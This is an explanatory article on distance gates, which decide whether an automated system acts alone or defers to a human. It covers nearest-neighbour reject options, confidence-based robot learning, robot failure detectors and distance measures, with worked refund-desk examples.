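# Distance to past cases as a test for when an automated system may act and when it should defer to a human

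## What is a distance gate?

A distance gate is a rule that divides decisions between an automated system and a person. The system stores past cases with the decisions people made in them, and handles a new case by copying the decision from the most similar past one. Before acting, it measures the distance between the two cases. It acts alone if the distance is short and passes the case to a human if the store holds nothing similar. The rule is one form of what machine-learning researchers call the reject option, in which a program withholds an answer that would probably be wrong.

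An online shop might use a distance gate to handle refund requests. A customer wants her money back for a kettle that stopped heating nine days after delivery. The system searches past requests, finds one in which a clerk refunded a kettle that failed after eleven days, and refunds this one too. The next customer wants a refund on a piano-tuning voucher because the piano burned in a house fire. The nearest past request concerns an expired cinema voucher, which is too distant for the system to act on, so it leaves the decision to a clerk and adds the clerk's answer to its past cases.

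### Deciding by past cases

The store of past cases is called the case base, and the general method is case-based reasoning. Most machine-learning methods reduce their examples to a compact set of rules or numbers. A case-based system keeps the examples and does nearly all of its work when a new case arrives, as the section *Case-Based Reasoning* in the university textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* explains. *Case-Based Reasoning*, Watson and Marir's review of the field's early years, lists what a past case typically holds: the problem, the solution and sometimes the outcome. The outcome matters a good deal for a gate because the problem and solution show only what the clerk did, not whether the clerk was right.

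Watson and Marir trace the method to Roger Schank and Robert Abelson's 1977 work on how people remember stereotyped events, such as restaurant visits, and to programs that Schank's group at Yale built in the early 1980s. Law was a natural early application. HYPO, a program from the University of Massachusetts, used legal precedents to construct arguments for both the defence and the prosecution.

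Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza described the method in 1994 as a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise, retain. At the refund desk, the system retrieves the most similar past requests and reuses the decision, substituting the price of the new kettle. Somebody revises the result if it turns out badly, and the system retains the new request and its solution as another past case. Watson and Marir remark that this cycle rarely ran without human help. Many tools of the time only retrieved and reused cases, and left revision to the people who managed the case base. In the textbook's example of a help desk for computer faults, a person may help with the diagnosis, but only after the system has tried the retrieved solutions and none has worked. That is acceptable for a printer fault but much less so for a payment. With a gate, the choice between acting and deferring to a person is made before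 the system acts.

The simplest way to reuse a past case is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new item the class of the nearest item whose class is already known (Cover and Hart, *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, 1967). A common extension takes the most frequent decision among the k nearest neighbours. If k = 3 and the three closest past requests led to two refunds and one refusal, the system grants a refund.

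This rule ignores how near the neighbours are. The burned piano has a nearest neighbour, just as the kettle does. The survey *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers* (Dalitz, 2009) recounts a mathematical justification for ignoring distance. Cover and Hart proved that as the number of past cases grows without limit, the distance from a new case to its nearest neighbour shrinks to zero. Real case bases are finite, so the distance stays above zero and varies from case to case, which means a system can use it.

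### The rule and its two measures

Let d be the distance from the new case to its nearest neighbour, and let τ (the Greek letter tau) be the threshold, the limit that somebody has set for acting alone. The gate is then:

- if d < τ, the system acts alone;
- otherwise, it defers to a human.

*Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009) uses almost exactly this rule, along with a second test, in an algorithm for a robot learning a task from a human teacher.

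The gate uses only the position of the new case relative to past ones, not how the system would decide it. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), calls this arrangement a separated rejector, a filter that stands in front of the part that makes the decision. The filter can be added to any existing system without retraining it, and anyone can see why a given case went to a human. The drawback is that the filter has no access to the system's output. If the system consistently gets one sort of kettle wrong, and the case base is full of such kettles, the gate will let them all through.

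Two numbers describe how a gate performs. Coverage is the share of all cases on which the system acts alone. Accepted-case error is the share of those cases that it decides wrongly. Here are ten invented refund requests in order of distance. The third column shows whether the copied decision would have been right.

| Request | Distance d | Copied decision | Gate at τ = 0.25 | Gate at τ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
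| 1 | 0.05 | right | act | act |
| 2 | 0.08 | wrong | act | act |
| 3 | 0.12 | right | act | act |
| 4 | 0.17 | right | act | act |
| 5 | 0.22 | right | act | act |
| 6 | 0.34 | right | defer | act |
| 7 | 0.41 | wrong | defer | act |
| 8 | 0.48 | wrong | defer | act |
| 9 | 0.70 | wrong | defer | defer |
| 10 | 0.95 | right | defer | defer |

At τ = 0.50, the system acts on eight of the ten requests and gets three wrong, so coverage is 80% and accepted-case error is 37.5%. At τ = 0.25, it acts on five and gets one wrong, so coverage is 50% and accepted-case error is 20%. Without a gate, it would act on all ten and get four wrong, an error rate of 40%.

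The stricter threshold roughly halves the error but raises the number of requests sent to the clerk from two to five. The system would have handled two of those five (requests 6 and 10) correctly. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) named this the risk-coverage trade-off in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. Error or coverage alone is close to meaningless. For example, a system can reach a very low error on accepted cases by acting on almost nothing. Hendrickx and colleagues also describe a check that compares the share of would-be mistakes among the deferred cases with the share in the whole set. At τ = 0.25, those shares are 60% and 40%. Deferring requests at random would make both about 40%, so the distance does carry some information in this example.

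A lower threshold does not always give a lower error. At τ = 0.10, the system would act only on requests 1 and 2 and get one of them wrong. Its accepted-case error would be 50%, which is higher than with no gate.

### Unfamiliar cases and ambiguous cases

Suppose request 2 concerns a pair of opened headphones that the customer sent back on day 29. In the nearest past case, at distance 0.08, a clerk paid the refund for another pair of opened headphones. In an almost identical case, at distance 0.09, a different clerk refused. The system has plenty of past cases of returned headphones, but clerks decided similar ones differently. No value of τ can fix this conflict, because the request is close to its past cases.

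Chernova and Veloso distinguish two situations in which their robot needs its teacher, and the same distinction applies to a distance gate. A case may be unfamiliar, meaning far from every past case, or ambiguous, meaning close to past cases that people decided in different ways. The textbook illustrates ambiguity with a program that uses four features of an online article to predict whether a user will read or skip it. One new article has no exact match, but six past articles each match it on three of the four features. The user read three of those articles and skipped the other three, so the prediction depends on which features count for more.

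Ambiguous and unfamiliar cases also have different causes. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, follow a later version of the survey by Hendrickx and colleagues in attributing ambiguity to overlapping classes and mistaken labels, and unfamiliarity to rarity and changes in the kind of cases that arrive. These causes affect how useful the clerk's answers are for future cases. Each answer to an unfamiliar case fills a gap in the case base, so similar requests will then fall within the threshold. The gain from answering ambiguous cases is less certain. Chernova and Veloso expect that further demonstrations may settle some of them, but Hendrickx and colleagues point out that more data will not help where the recorded features leave out whatever made the difference. If the two clerks disagreed because one pair of headphones smelled of smoke,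 and the shop's form has no field for smell, a thousand more returns will not reduce the overlap.

A test for ambiguity has to use the decisions in the neighbouring cases. *The Nearest Neighbor Classification Rule with a Reject Option* (Hellman, 1970) proposes acting only if at least k′ of the k nearest neighbours agree. With k = 5 and k′ = 4, a split of three to two goes to a human. But the rule doesn't check how far away the neighbours are, so a case with five remote neighbours that happen to agree will pass. The system might approve a voucher for a burned piano because the five nearest cases were all approved vouchers for expired cinema tickets.

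One might hope that a measure with distances in it would cover both situations at once. Dalitz describes a candidate, due to Belur Dasarathy, that relies on the nearest unlike neighbour, the closest past case with a different decision from the one that the system proposes. The score is

1 − (distance to the nearest neighbour) / (distance to the nearest unlike neighbour).

For the headphones this gives 1 − 0.08/0.09, or about 0.11, which is rightly low. For a kettle with its nearest neighbour at 0.05 and its nearest unlike neighbour at 0.60, it gives about 0.92. The score measures ambiguity well, but it doesn't measure unfamiliarity, because it depends only on the ratio of the two distances. If both of the kettle's distances were a hundred times larger, the request would lie far outside anything in the case base, but the score would still be about 0.92.

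So a careful system runs two tests and acts only if the case passes both. Chernova and Veloso's robot does this: it acts if the distance is below one threshold and the confidence of its classifier is above another. (A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes, here the possible actions. Its confidence is a number that it attaches to the choice.)

A classifier can report high confidence in a situation it has no experience of, so the second test is not enough on its own. Chernova and Veloso give the example of past cases plotted as points in a ring around an empty middle. Many classifiers trained on these points will give their highest confidence to the centre, where there has never been a past case.

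The reason is easiest to see in a classifier that summarises each class by its average and treats inputs near the average as typical. The average of a ring is its centre. Dalitz supplies a formula that makes the point exact. For past cases x₁ to xₙ with mean x̄, the average squared distance from a new case x to all of them is

(1/n) Σ |x − xᵢ|² = |x − x̄|² + (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − x̄|².

The second term on the right is the spread of the past cases and does not depend on x, so the average squared distance varies only with the distance from x to the mean. If the past cases are evenly spaced on a ring of radius 1, the average squared distance is 1 at the empty centre and 2 at any past case. A system that judged familiarity by this average would rate the centre as more familiar than its own past cases. The distance to the nearest past case gives the right order, since it is 1 at the centre and 0 at a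 past case. The gate therefore uses the nearest past case, or a handful of near ones, rather than the whole case base.

Hendrickx and colleagues give a more general reason why confidence falls short, which is that classifiers that learn only the boundary between classes, including most standard neural networks, hold no information about where the training cases were dense and where there were none. The designer can't simply add a class for "unknown" because, as Dalitz notes, the training data by definition contains no unknown cases and so can't show how they are distributed. Methods that count nearby cases or measure the distance to them do capture density, but they typically don't use the decisions made in those cases. A model of density and decisions together can be used for both tests, but it is hard to estimate when a case has many features.

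### Origins

The distance gate descends from the "distance reject", a later form of the reject option. The reject option began with machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, designed a recogniser for characters that wear or noise had damaged, with one channel for each character and an extra channel for rejection, and asked how to get the fewest errors for a given rate of rejection. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived a general relation between the error and rejection rates. His rule withholds an answer when even the most probable class is not probable enough. It assumes that all the classes and their probabilities are known, so ambiguity is the only possible reason to reject. In the same year, Hellman extended the option to systems that have only a set of past cases, but his rule was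 also a test of agreement. According to Dalitz, Bernard Dubuisson and Mylène Masson named Chow's version "ambiguity reject" in 1993 and added the distance reject for inputs too far from all the training examples.

Builders of expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's advice, came to the problem separately. *Generating Estimates of Classification Confidence for a Case-Based Spam Filter* (Delany, Cunningham and colleagues, 2005) cites TEIRESIAS, an early program whose designer wanted it to admit ignorance rather than give risky advice. In case-based reasoning, the work came largely from William Cheetham, who wrote his 1996 doctoral thesis on it. *System and method for estimating a measure of confidence in a match* (Cheetham and Cuddihy, 1998), a General Electric patent, derives a confidence function from the existing case base and applies it to each match between a new case and an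 old one. *Case-Based Reasoning with Confidence* (Cheetham, 2000) presents the resulting value as a way for users to know when they should not use the system's answer. A year later, Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley let SIROCCO, a case-based program for questions of engineering ethics, reply "don't know". Delany and colleagues report that it then gave fewer wrong answers but lost a small number of right ones.

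## How does a complete system with such a gate work?

Chernova and Veloso built the two tests into a full learning algorithm for robots, Confidence-Based Autonomy. Its past cases are demonstrations, each recording a state (the list of numbers that describes the robot's situation) and the action a human teacher chose in that state. The robot starts with no demonstrations and collects them while it practises the task.

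### The loop, step by step

Each time the robot finishes an action, it does the following:

1. It reads its sensors to get its current state.
2. It finds the nearest demonstration and computes the straight-line (Euclidean) distance d to it.
3. It passes the state to its classifier, which returns an action and a confidence c.
4. If d is below the distance threshold and c is above the confidence threshold, it carries out that action.
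5. Otherwise it pauses and asks the teacher what to do.
6. It stores the teacher's answer as a new demonstration, retrains the classifier, recomputes both thresholds and carries out the teacher's action.

At the start, the distance threshold is zero and the confidence threshold is infinite, so the robot asks about everything. It asks less as demonstrations accumulate. The robot stores only the teacher's choices, so its own mistakes can't become precedents.

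While it waits for an answer, the robot keeps reading its sensors and repeating both tests. If the scene changes to a familiar one, the robot carries on without the teacher. If the teacher answers first, the algorithm pairs the answer with the latest state, since that is probably the one the teacher was looking at.

The teacher can also step in without being asked. She watches the robot act alone and, when it makes a mistake, tells it which action it should have taken. The algorithm attaches this correction to the state in which the robot made the decision. If a car has come too close to the one ahead, for example, the correction applies to the earlier moment when it should have changed lanes. In the version of the algorithm in Chernova's doctoral thesis, *Confidence-Based Robot Policy Learning from Demonstration* (2009), the robot still finishes the wrong action, because interrupting it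 could leave the robot in an unstable or unsafe state, so the correction improves only later decisions.

### How the robot sets its thresholds

The distance threshold is three times the average distance between a demonstration and its nearest neighbouring demonstration. The threshold therefore scales with the data, so nobody has to know in advance what counts as far. Chernova and Veloso give no reason for the factor of three.

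Under this rule, a single isolated demonstration can loosen the gate everywhere, because it raises the average distance on which the threshold is based. Suppose a state is a single number and the robot has demonstrations at 0, 1 and 2. The average nearest-neighbour distance is 1, so the threshold, three times the average, is 3. A new state at −4 goes to the teacher because its distance from the nearest demonstration is 4. If the teacher then adds a demonstration at 6, the nearest-neighbour distances become 1, 1, 1 and 4, which average 1.75, and the threshold rises to 5.25. The state at −4 now passes the distance test, although the robot has learned nothing about that region.

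For confidence, the algorithm computes several thresholds, one for each decision boundary, which in the driving experiment below meant one for each cluster of similar demonstrations in the classifier. It keeps some demonstrations out of training, lets the classifier predict their actions, and collects the mistakes. The threshold for boundary i is the average confidence of the mistakes made there:

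τᵢ = (1/|Mᵢ|) Σ c,

where Mᵢ is the set of those mistakes and the sum runs over their confidences. If there were no mistakes, the threshold is zero.

With three mistakes at confidences 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the threshold would be their average, 0.6, so a repeat of the third mistake would pass the test. Chernova and Veloso chose the average so that noisy data would not dominate, and mention the maximum as a more cautious option.

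Some states stay ambiguous no matter how often the robot asks the teacher. For example, when an obstacle is straight ahead with free space on both sides, the teacher may go left one day and right the next. In later work, Chernova and Veloso let the robot store "left or right" as an explicit choice in such states.

### The driving experiment

Chernova and Veloso tested the algorithm on a simulated highway. The learner drives at a fixed 60 mph among cars doing 20 to 40 mph, so it has to steer around them. At each decision it stays in its lane or moves one lane left or right, and it may use the shoulders. Its state consists of its lane number and three noisy distances, one to the nearest car in each traffic lane.

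Every condition began with the same 300 demonstrations, about a minute of the teacher's driving. After every 100 additional demonstrations, the learner drove for 1,000 timesteps on a stretch of road it had not trained on. The collision rate is the share of those timesteps in which it was touching another car. The teacher scored 0%, and a car that always drove straight ahead in the middle lane would have scored 30%.

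| How the learner got its demonstrations | Demonstrations needed | Final collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher chose them, anticipating what would help | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Learner asked, one fixed confidence threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Learner asked, several computed thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher only corrected mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Learner asked (several thresholds) and teacher corrected | 703 | 0% |

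With several thresholds, the learner finished training with fewer than half the demonstrations that the teacher had thought necessary, so it was good at finding the states where it needed help. But both learners that relied on their own requests stopped asking while they were still hitting cars, typically by merging too close to another vehicle and touching its bumper. By then they were acting alone in every state, so the states where they made these mistakes had passed both tests. More practice would not have helped much, because a learner doesn't ask for help when it is confident, even if it is wrong. The teacher could see the collisions and supply the missing demonstrations.

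Corrections alone also reached 0%, with 156 fewer demonstrations than the combined method. However, the learner had 278 collisions during training, against 188 with the combined method. The teacher also had to watch the whole time, with the simulator slowed from five frames per second to two so that she could correct accurately. In the combined method, the learner's requests produced 83% of the demonstrations, most of them early on, but corrections made up 73% of the last hundred.

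These figures come from one teacher, who was one of the authors, with one result per condition. A rate of 1.9% is 19 timesteps out of 1,000, perhaps only a few bumps, so the difference between 1.9% and 2.7% means little. The zeros are also partly due to the stopping rule, because training with corrections continued until the teacher had nothing left to correct, whereas the learners that only asked finished when their requests ran out. Still, the zeros were measured on a road that the learner had not trained on, and these limitations do not easily explain the confident mistakes in the other conditions.

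None of the five conditions isolates the distance test. The three in which the learner asked use both tests, and the other two use neither. Chernova and Veloso also don't report how many requests came from distance and how many from low confidence. The thesis chapter on the two tests repeats the driving results and doesn't test distance separately. The case for the distance test therefore rests on the example of the ring of past cases around an empty centre, which is a good argument but doesn't measure how much the test helps. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Confidence-Based Demonstrations* (2017), Wang and Taylor read more into Chernova and Veloso's paper, crediting it with showing that nearest-neighbour distance provides a measure of confidence.

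The experiment also covers only the learning phase. Chernova and Veloso suggest keeping the tests on afterwards to catch system errors and unexpected inputs, but they leave that to further studies.

### The assumption that the robot can stop

Chernova and Veloso explicitly assume that the robot can pause. In their simulator it can, because the traffic freezes during each request. A Sony AIBO, a robot dog that learned to walk round a corridor maze in Chernova's thesis, could also pause. It already had to stand still between actions to average 15 readings from its noisy distance sensor, so a request only delayed it. It needed 53 demonstrations over five laps and then walked ten more laps correctly on its own.

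A refund desk can also wait for a human, but a real car at 60 mph can't, and stopping in the lane may be more dangerous than the action it referred to the human. A designer who can't assume a safe pause has to decide what the system does until a human answers. Wang and Taylor's agents fall back on a default action, such as doing nothing, which is acceptable in the video game and simulated football where they were tested, but on a road somebody else has to be ready to drive.

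*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduces SafeDAgger. Its predecessor, DAgger, lets the learner drive part of the time and asks an expert for the right action in every state it reaches, which soon exhausts a human expert. SafeDAgger adds a second trained model, the safety policy, which predicts whether the learner's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. When it predicts that it will, the expert drives, and the expert labels only those states.

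The safety policy replaces the distance to past cases with a direct estimate of whether the learner is about to make a mistake, which is closer to what the designer wants to know. But the estimate comes from another trained model, which may also fail in unfamiliar states. Zhang and Cho expect it to be more reliable than the learner because it has extra training data and an easier task. For example, telling a crowded road from an empty one is simpler than steering. In a racing simulator, SafeDAgger needed fewer queries than DAgger and produced a learner that crashed less. However, the expert was a rule-based program with full knowledge of the simulated world, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person could take over on short notice.

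*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the human decide when to switch control. An expert watches the car, takes over when it seems unsafe, and drives until she chooses to hand control back. Kelly and colleagues argue that when a machine switches control back and forth, the driver loses the feedback she needs, feels a lag in the controls and starts to drive differently. They tested the method in simulation and on a real car among simulated obstacles, with a safety driver on board. They warn that it doesn't suit settings where the human can't spot danger and react quickly.

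HG-DAgger still computes a warning signal called doubt, which is the disagreement among several neural networks trained on the same task. Kelly and colleagues expect doubt to be high where training data are sparse. They consider Chernova and Veloso's factor of three ad hoc and instead learn a threshold from the expert, by averaging the doubt at the last quarter of her interventions. In their experiments, they used this threshold only to assess the finished driver, never to trigger a handover.

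*Robot-gated* learning, in which the machine decides when to ask for help, nevertheless remained attractive. The practical reason, given in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), is that constant monitoring is a heavy burden on the supervisor. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) bases the decision to ask on both novelty and risk, within a budget for human help.

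### Robots that ask for help in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work concerns vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. A separate detector checks for signs of failure so that the robot can stop or a person can take over. Researchers disagree about how much the detector should rely on distance to past data.

*SAFE* (2025) raises the main objection to using distance as the test. A general-purpose robot is often given tasks it hasn't trained on, and it completes about 30% to 60% of them, so a detector that treated everything unfamiliar as failure would keep interrupting work that was going well. *SAFE* instead trains a small network to predict failure from the robot's internal embeddings.

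*SAFE* includes several distance-based detectors in its comparison. They store embeddings from past successful and failed runs, and subtract the distance to the failures from the distance to the successes. A high score means the robot is far from its successes and close to its failures. Unlike a distance gate, these detectors keep a separate store of failures. The figures below are averages over four simulated benchmarks. They give the chance, in percent, that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

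| Detector | Tasks seen in training | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, cosine distance | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| Nearest neighbours, Euclidean distance | 80.9 | 69.6 |
| Distance to cluster centres | 64.4 | 58.4 |
| Trained network (the simpler of two versions) | 81.4 | 78.0 |

On familiar tasks, looking up past cases worked as well as the trained network. On unseen tasks the network led by about four points on average, but most of that lead came from one benchmark, where each robot had only a single unseen task. On another benchmark, cosine distance scored 84.6 on unseen tasks against the network's 80.4. The evidence against distance is therefore weaker than the averages suggest.

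The poor result for cluster centres is more clear-cut. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a method that simplifies the embeddings, summarises them by 64 centres and measures the distance to the closest one. This saves storage but seems to discard much of the useful detail in individual past cases.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) keeps the distance test and adds a second one. The first test measures the distance from the robot's current internal features to the average of the training data, scaled by how widely the data spread in each direction. Because it measures distance to an average, it is exposed to the ring problem. The second test compares overlapping plans. The robot plans a short series of movements, carries out the first few and plans again, and when it is in trouble, the new plan tends to contradict the previous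 one. The alarm sounds if either measure crosses its threshold.

The two tests catch different failures. With one of Seligmann and colleagues' two models, the consistency test scored 0.97 on a task with cups, where 1 is perfect detection, and the distance test scored 0.78. On a task with a drawer, the distance test scored 0.90 and the consistency test 0.83. Combined, they scored 0.93 on the cups and 0.91 on the drawer. The distance test did well when the robot kept retrying the same movement, and it tended to raise the alarm earlier. Neither test reliably catches a robot that steadily does something other than what it was told, because its features look normal and its plans agree. The highway learner made the same sort of confident mistake. Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on the detector alone for safety around people.

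*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also found that several specialised monitors allowed earlier and more reliable intervention than any single one. *ActProbe* (2026) uses no past data in its test, only the size of the robot's planned movements and their consistency from one plan to the next. On unseen tasks, it detected failures early more accurately than the methods it was compared with. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) describes a different kind of robot, with a language model as its planner, that tests for ambiguity and asks a person when several actions remain plausible.

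Familiarity can also guide what the human does after taking over. In *RaC* (2025), the operator first steers the robot back into a familiar region and then demonstrates the correct way to continue. The run then ends, because later states would result from both human and robot control and would be less useful for training the robot to handle the situations it gets into by itself.

All these detectors check for problems on the robot's side. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, also consider whether the human's help is likely to be useful. Their robot explores tunnels, and a remote operator can suggest where it should go next. They trained it on records of 134 simulated missions to estimate how much progress it would make alone and how much after help. The training penalised requests that led to no progress.

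Jiang and colleagues compared the learned policy with other rules, including a much simpler one that called the operator if the robot had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or had explored no new ground in 10 seconds. They found that the robot explored more efficiently and sent fewer unnecessary alerts with the learned policy, both in simulation and in a study with a physical robot. The policy helped novice operators without making experts worse. It has no distance test, so it does not call the operator just because a tunnel is unfamiliar.

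## How is the distance to past cases measured?

The distance between two cases depends on which features the system compares and how much each one counts. In the simplest systems, a designer chooses the features by hand. Suppose a past refund request was for $40 from a customer with a 24-month-old account, and a new one is for $70 from a customer with a 12-month-old account. The requests differ by $30 and by 12 months, and dollars can't be added to months. The designer therefore divides each difference by a typical scale for that feature. With scales of $50 and 24 months, the differences become 0.6 and 0.5, and the Euclidean distance is

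√(0.6² + 0.5²) = 0.78.

Without scaling, the distance would be √(30² + 12²), or about 32, and the dollar difference would contribute 86% of the sum under the root. If the shop recorded account age in days instead of months, the same two requests would be about 366 apart, almost entirely because of account age.

One common method divides each difference by the feature's range, the largest past value minus the smallest. But a single past request for $5,000 would make the range so large that a $30 difference would become 0.006. The standard deviation, which measures the typical spread around the average, is less sensitive to one extreme value.

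### Weights, categories and missing values

Some features matter more than others, so the designer can give each one a weight:

d(x, y) = √( Σ w · ((x − y) / s)² ),

where the sum runs over the features, s is the scale of a feature and w is its weight. If the amount gets a weight of 4 and account age a weight of 1, the distance between the two requests rises from 0.78 to 1.3. An irrelevant feature, such as the day of the month, should get a weight of zero because it only pushes similar cases apart. Redundant features also cause trouble. A shop that stores the price in both dollars and euros counts the same difference twice.

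A program can also search for good weights. *Advances in Instance-Based Learning Algorithms* (Wilson, 1997) does this with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of weights and keeps the versions that perform best. But if no past customer reported a fire, a "damaged by fire" field would have had no effect on past decisions, and the search might give it no weight. The distance gate would then place the burned piano as close to past cases as an undamaged one.

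Categories such as product type have no numerical difference, so the simplest rule counts a match as 0 and a mismatch as 1. If the two requests above were for a kettle and a toaster, the distance would be √(0.61 + 1), or 1.27. Under this rule, a kettle is as far from a toaster as it is from a piano. Wilson also covers the value difference metric, which compares categories by how past cases in them were decided. If clerks refunded 90% of kettles, 88% of toasters and 20% of opened headphones, then kettles are close to toasters and far from opened headphones.

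The distance measure also needs a rule for missing values. If the new customer checked out as a guest, there is no account age to compare. Leaving account age out of the sum gives a distance of 0.6 instead of 0.78, so the missing information makes the request look more familiar. Averaging over the available features instead of summing corrects for this. A more cautious rule counts the missing value as a full mismatch, which gives a distance of √(0.36 + 1), or 1.17, and makes deferral more likely.

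### Distances between embeddings

Hand-chosen features don't capture much of a photograph or a customer's written complaint. For these, the system can use an embedding, the list of numbers a trained model uses to represent an input. An embedding often comes from the second-to-last layer of a neural network and may contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. None of them has a plain meaning like "price", so the designer can't use judgement to decide how much each should count toward the distance.

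Euclidean distance works on embeddings as it does on any list of numbers. Cosine distance, the main alternative, treats each list as an arrow. It equals 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two arrows, so their lengths don't matter. The Euclidean distance between (3, 4) and (6, 8) is 5, but their cosine distance is 0 because the arrows point the same way.

If the system first divides every embedding by its length, the choice between Euclidean and cosine distance hardly matters. The squared Euclidean distance is then exactly twice the cosine distance, so both rank the neighbours in the same order, as *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) also notes. The threshold still depends on which distance is used, since a cosine distance of 0.02 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of 0.2.

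Mahalanobis distance also accounts for the way features vary together. The distance from a new case x to the mean μ of the past cases is

d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how widely each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features rises and falls together. Item price and refund amount, for example, usually rise together. Suppose their correlation is 0.9 and both have been rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A request one standard deviation above the mean on both has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.0. A request one above on price and one below on amount has a distance of about 4.5, because expensive items rarely come with small claims. The Euclidean distance is 1.4 for both.

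*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes how image classifiers usually keep a mean for each class and one covariance matrix for all classes, and measure the distance to the nearest class mean. This needs very little storage, but it treats the familiar region as a set of ellipsoids around the class means, as *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) describes. An ellipsoid is a poor fit for a class like "refund", which might contain one cluster of kettles and another of cinema tickets. The mean could fall in the gap between the clusters, which is the ring problem again. A gate can avoid this by replacing the mean μ with an individual past case and keeping the covariance matrix.

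### The deep nearest-neighbour method

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the assumption of ellipsoids and went back to individual cases. They worked on out-of-distribution detection, the machine-learning name for spotting inputs unlike the training data. They tested the embeddings of each class statistically and found that these didn't follow the bell-shaped distribution that Mahalanobis distance assumes. Their method has four steps:

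1. Run every training image through a trained classifier, take the embedding from the second-to-last layer and divide it by its length.
2. Do the same for the new image.
3. Compute the Euclidean distance from the new embedding to every stored one, and take the k-th smallest.
4. Accept the image as familiar if this distance is below a threshold, typically one that accepts 95% of familiar images.

Dividing by length in step 1 was essential. It cut the share of unfamiliar images that the method wrongly accepted by 61 percentage points on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Familiar images tend to have longer embeddings than unfamiliar ones, and long embeddings can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. For example, two familiar embeddings of length 20 at an angle of 60° are 20 apart. An unfamiliar embedding of length 5, at 80° to one of them, is slightly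 closer to it, at a distance of 19.8. After division by length, the distances are 1.0 for the familiar pair and 1.29 for the unfamiliar embedding, which is now correctly measured as farther away.

In the original ImageNet test, the nearest-neighbour method wrongly accepted 38% of unfamiliar images, compared with 63% for a Mahalanobis method on the same network. Sun and colleagues had trained this network to place images of the same class close together. With ordinary training, the nearest-neighbour method wrongly accepted 55%, so its success depended heavily on the embedding. *COMBOOD* (2026) cites an early comparison on OpenOOD, a shared benchmark, in which nearest neighbours also performed best among methods that leave the classifier unchanged.

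The method no longer leads overall. The table below shows Kim and Yoon's results from a newer version of OpenOOD. Each figure is the percentage chance that a method ranks a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small images in 10 and 100 classes, and the ImageNet column averages results over three networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
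|---|---|---|---|
| Deep nearest neighbours | 91.8 | 78.4 | 83.4 |
| Mahalanobis, original | 88.1 | 66.9 | 80.2 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 90.8 | 82.8 | 87.8 |
| Classifier's highest class probability | 89.9 | 78.7 | 80.8 |

Nearest neighbours scored best on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it did no better than the classifier's own confidence. Mahalanobis++ differs from the original Mahalanobis method only in first dividing each embedding by its length. This added between 3 and 16 points, so some of the early lead that nearest neighbours had over the original method may have come from this step rather than from the use of neighbours.

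Nearest neighbours does worst when the unfamiliar images resemble familiar ones. In *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), it scored 89 to 91 on clearly different images and only 69 to 74 on similar ones, across three ImageNet networks. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a harder test from 655 ImageNet photographs whose subjects belong to none of the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a small fish) that ImageNet's labellers had marked as an electric ray. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, nearest neighbours let through 75% to 92% of these photographs across networks. It did worse than Mahalanobis++ on all eight networks and worse than the classifier's highest class probability on seven. A distance gate that uses nearest neighbours would catch a holiday photo uploaded in place of a receipt far more reliably than it would catch a receipt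 from the wrong shop.

Outside photography, the choice of distance can matter very little. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 detectors on models that predict the properties of materials, using whole groups of materials left out of training as the unfamiliar inputs. Cosine distance did best with an average of 53, and nearest neighbours scored 51, where 50 is equivalent to guessing. Even a classifier trained on the right answers averaged only 54, so most of these embeddings held little information about the difference between familiar and unfamiliar materials. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) reports a similar result for surveillance video, where nearest neighbours fell from 71 to 51 and Mahalanobis from 70 to 50 when the footage came from a different dataset.

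### The nearest case, the k-th nearest or an average

Suppose the three closest past requests are at distances 0.10, 0.60 and 0.65, which average 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, the gate would act if it used the nearest distance or the average, but defer if it used the third nearest.

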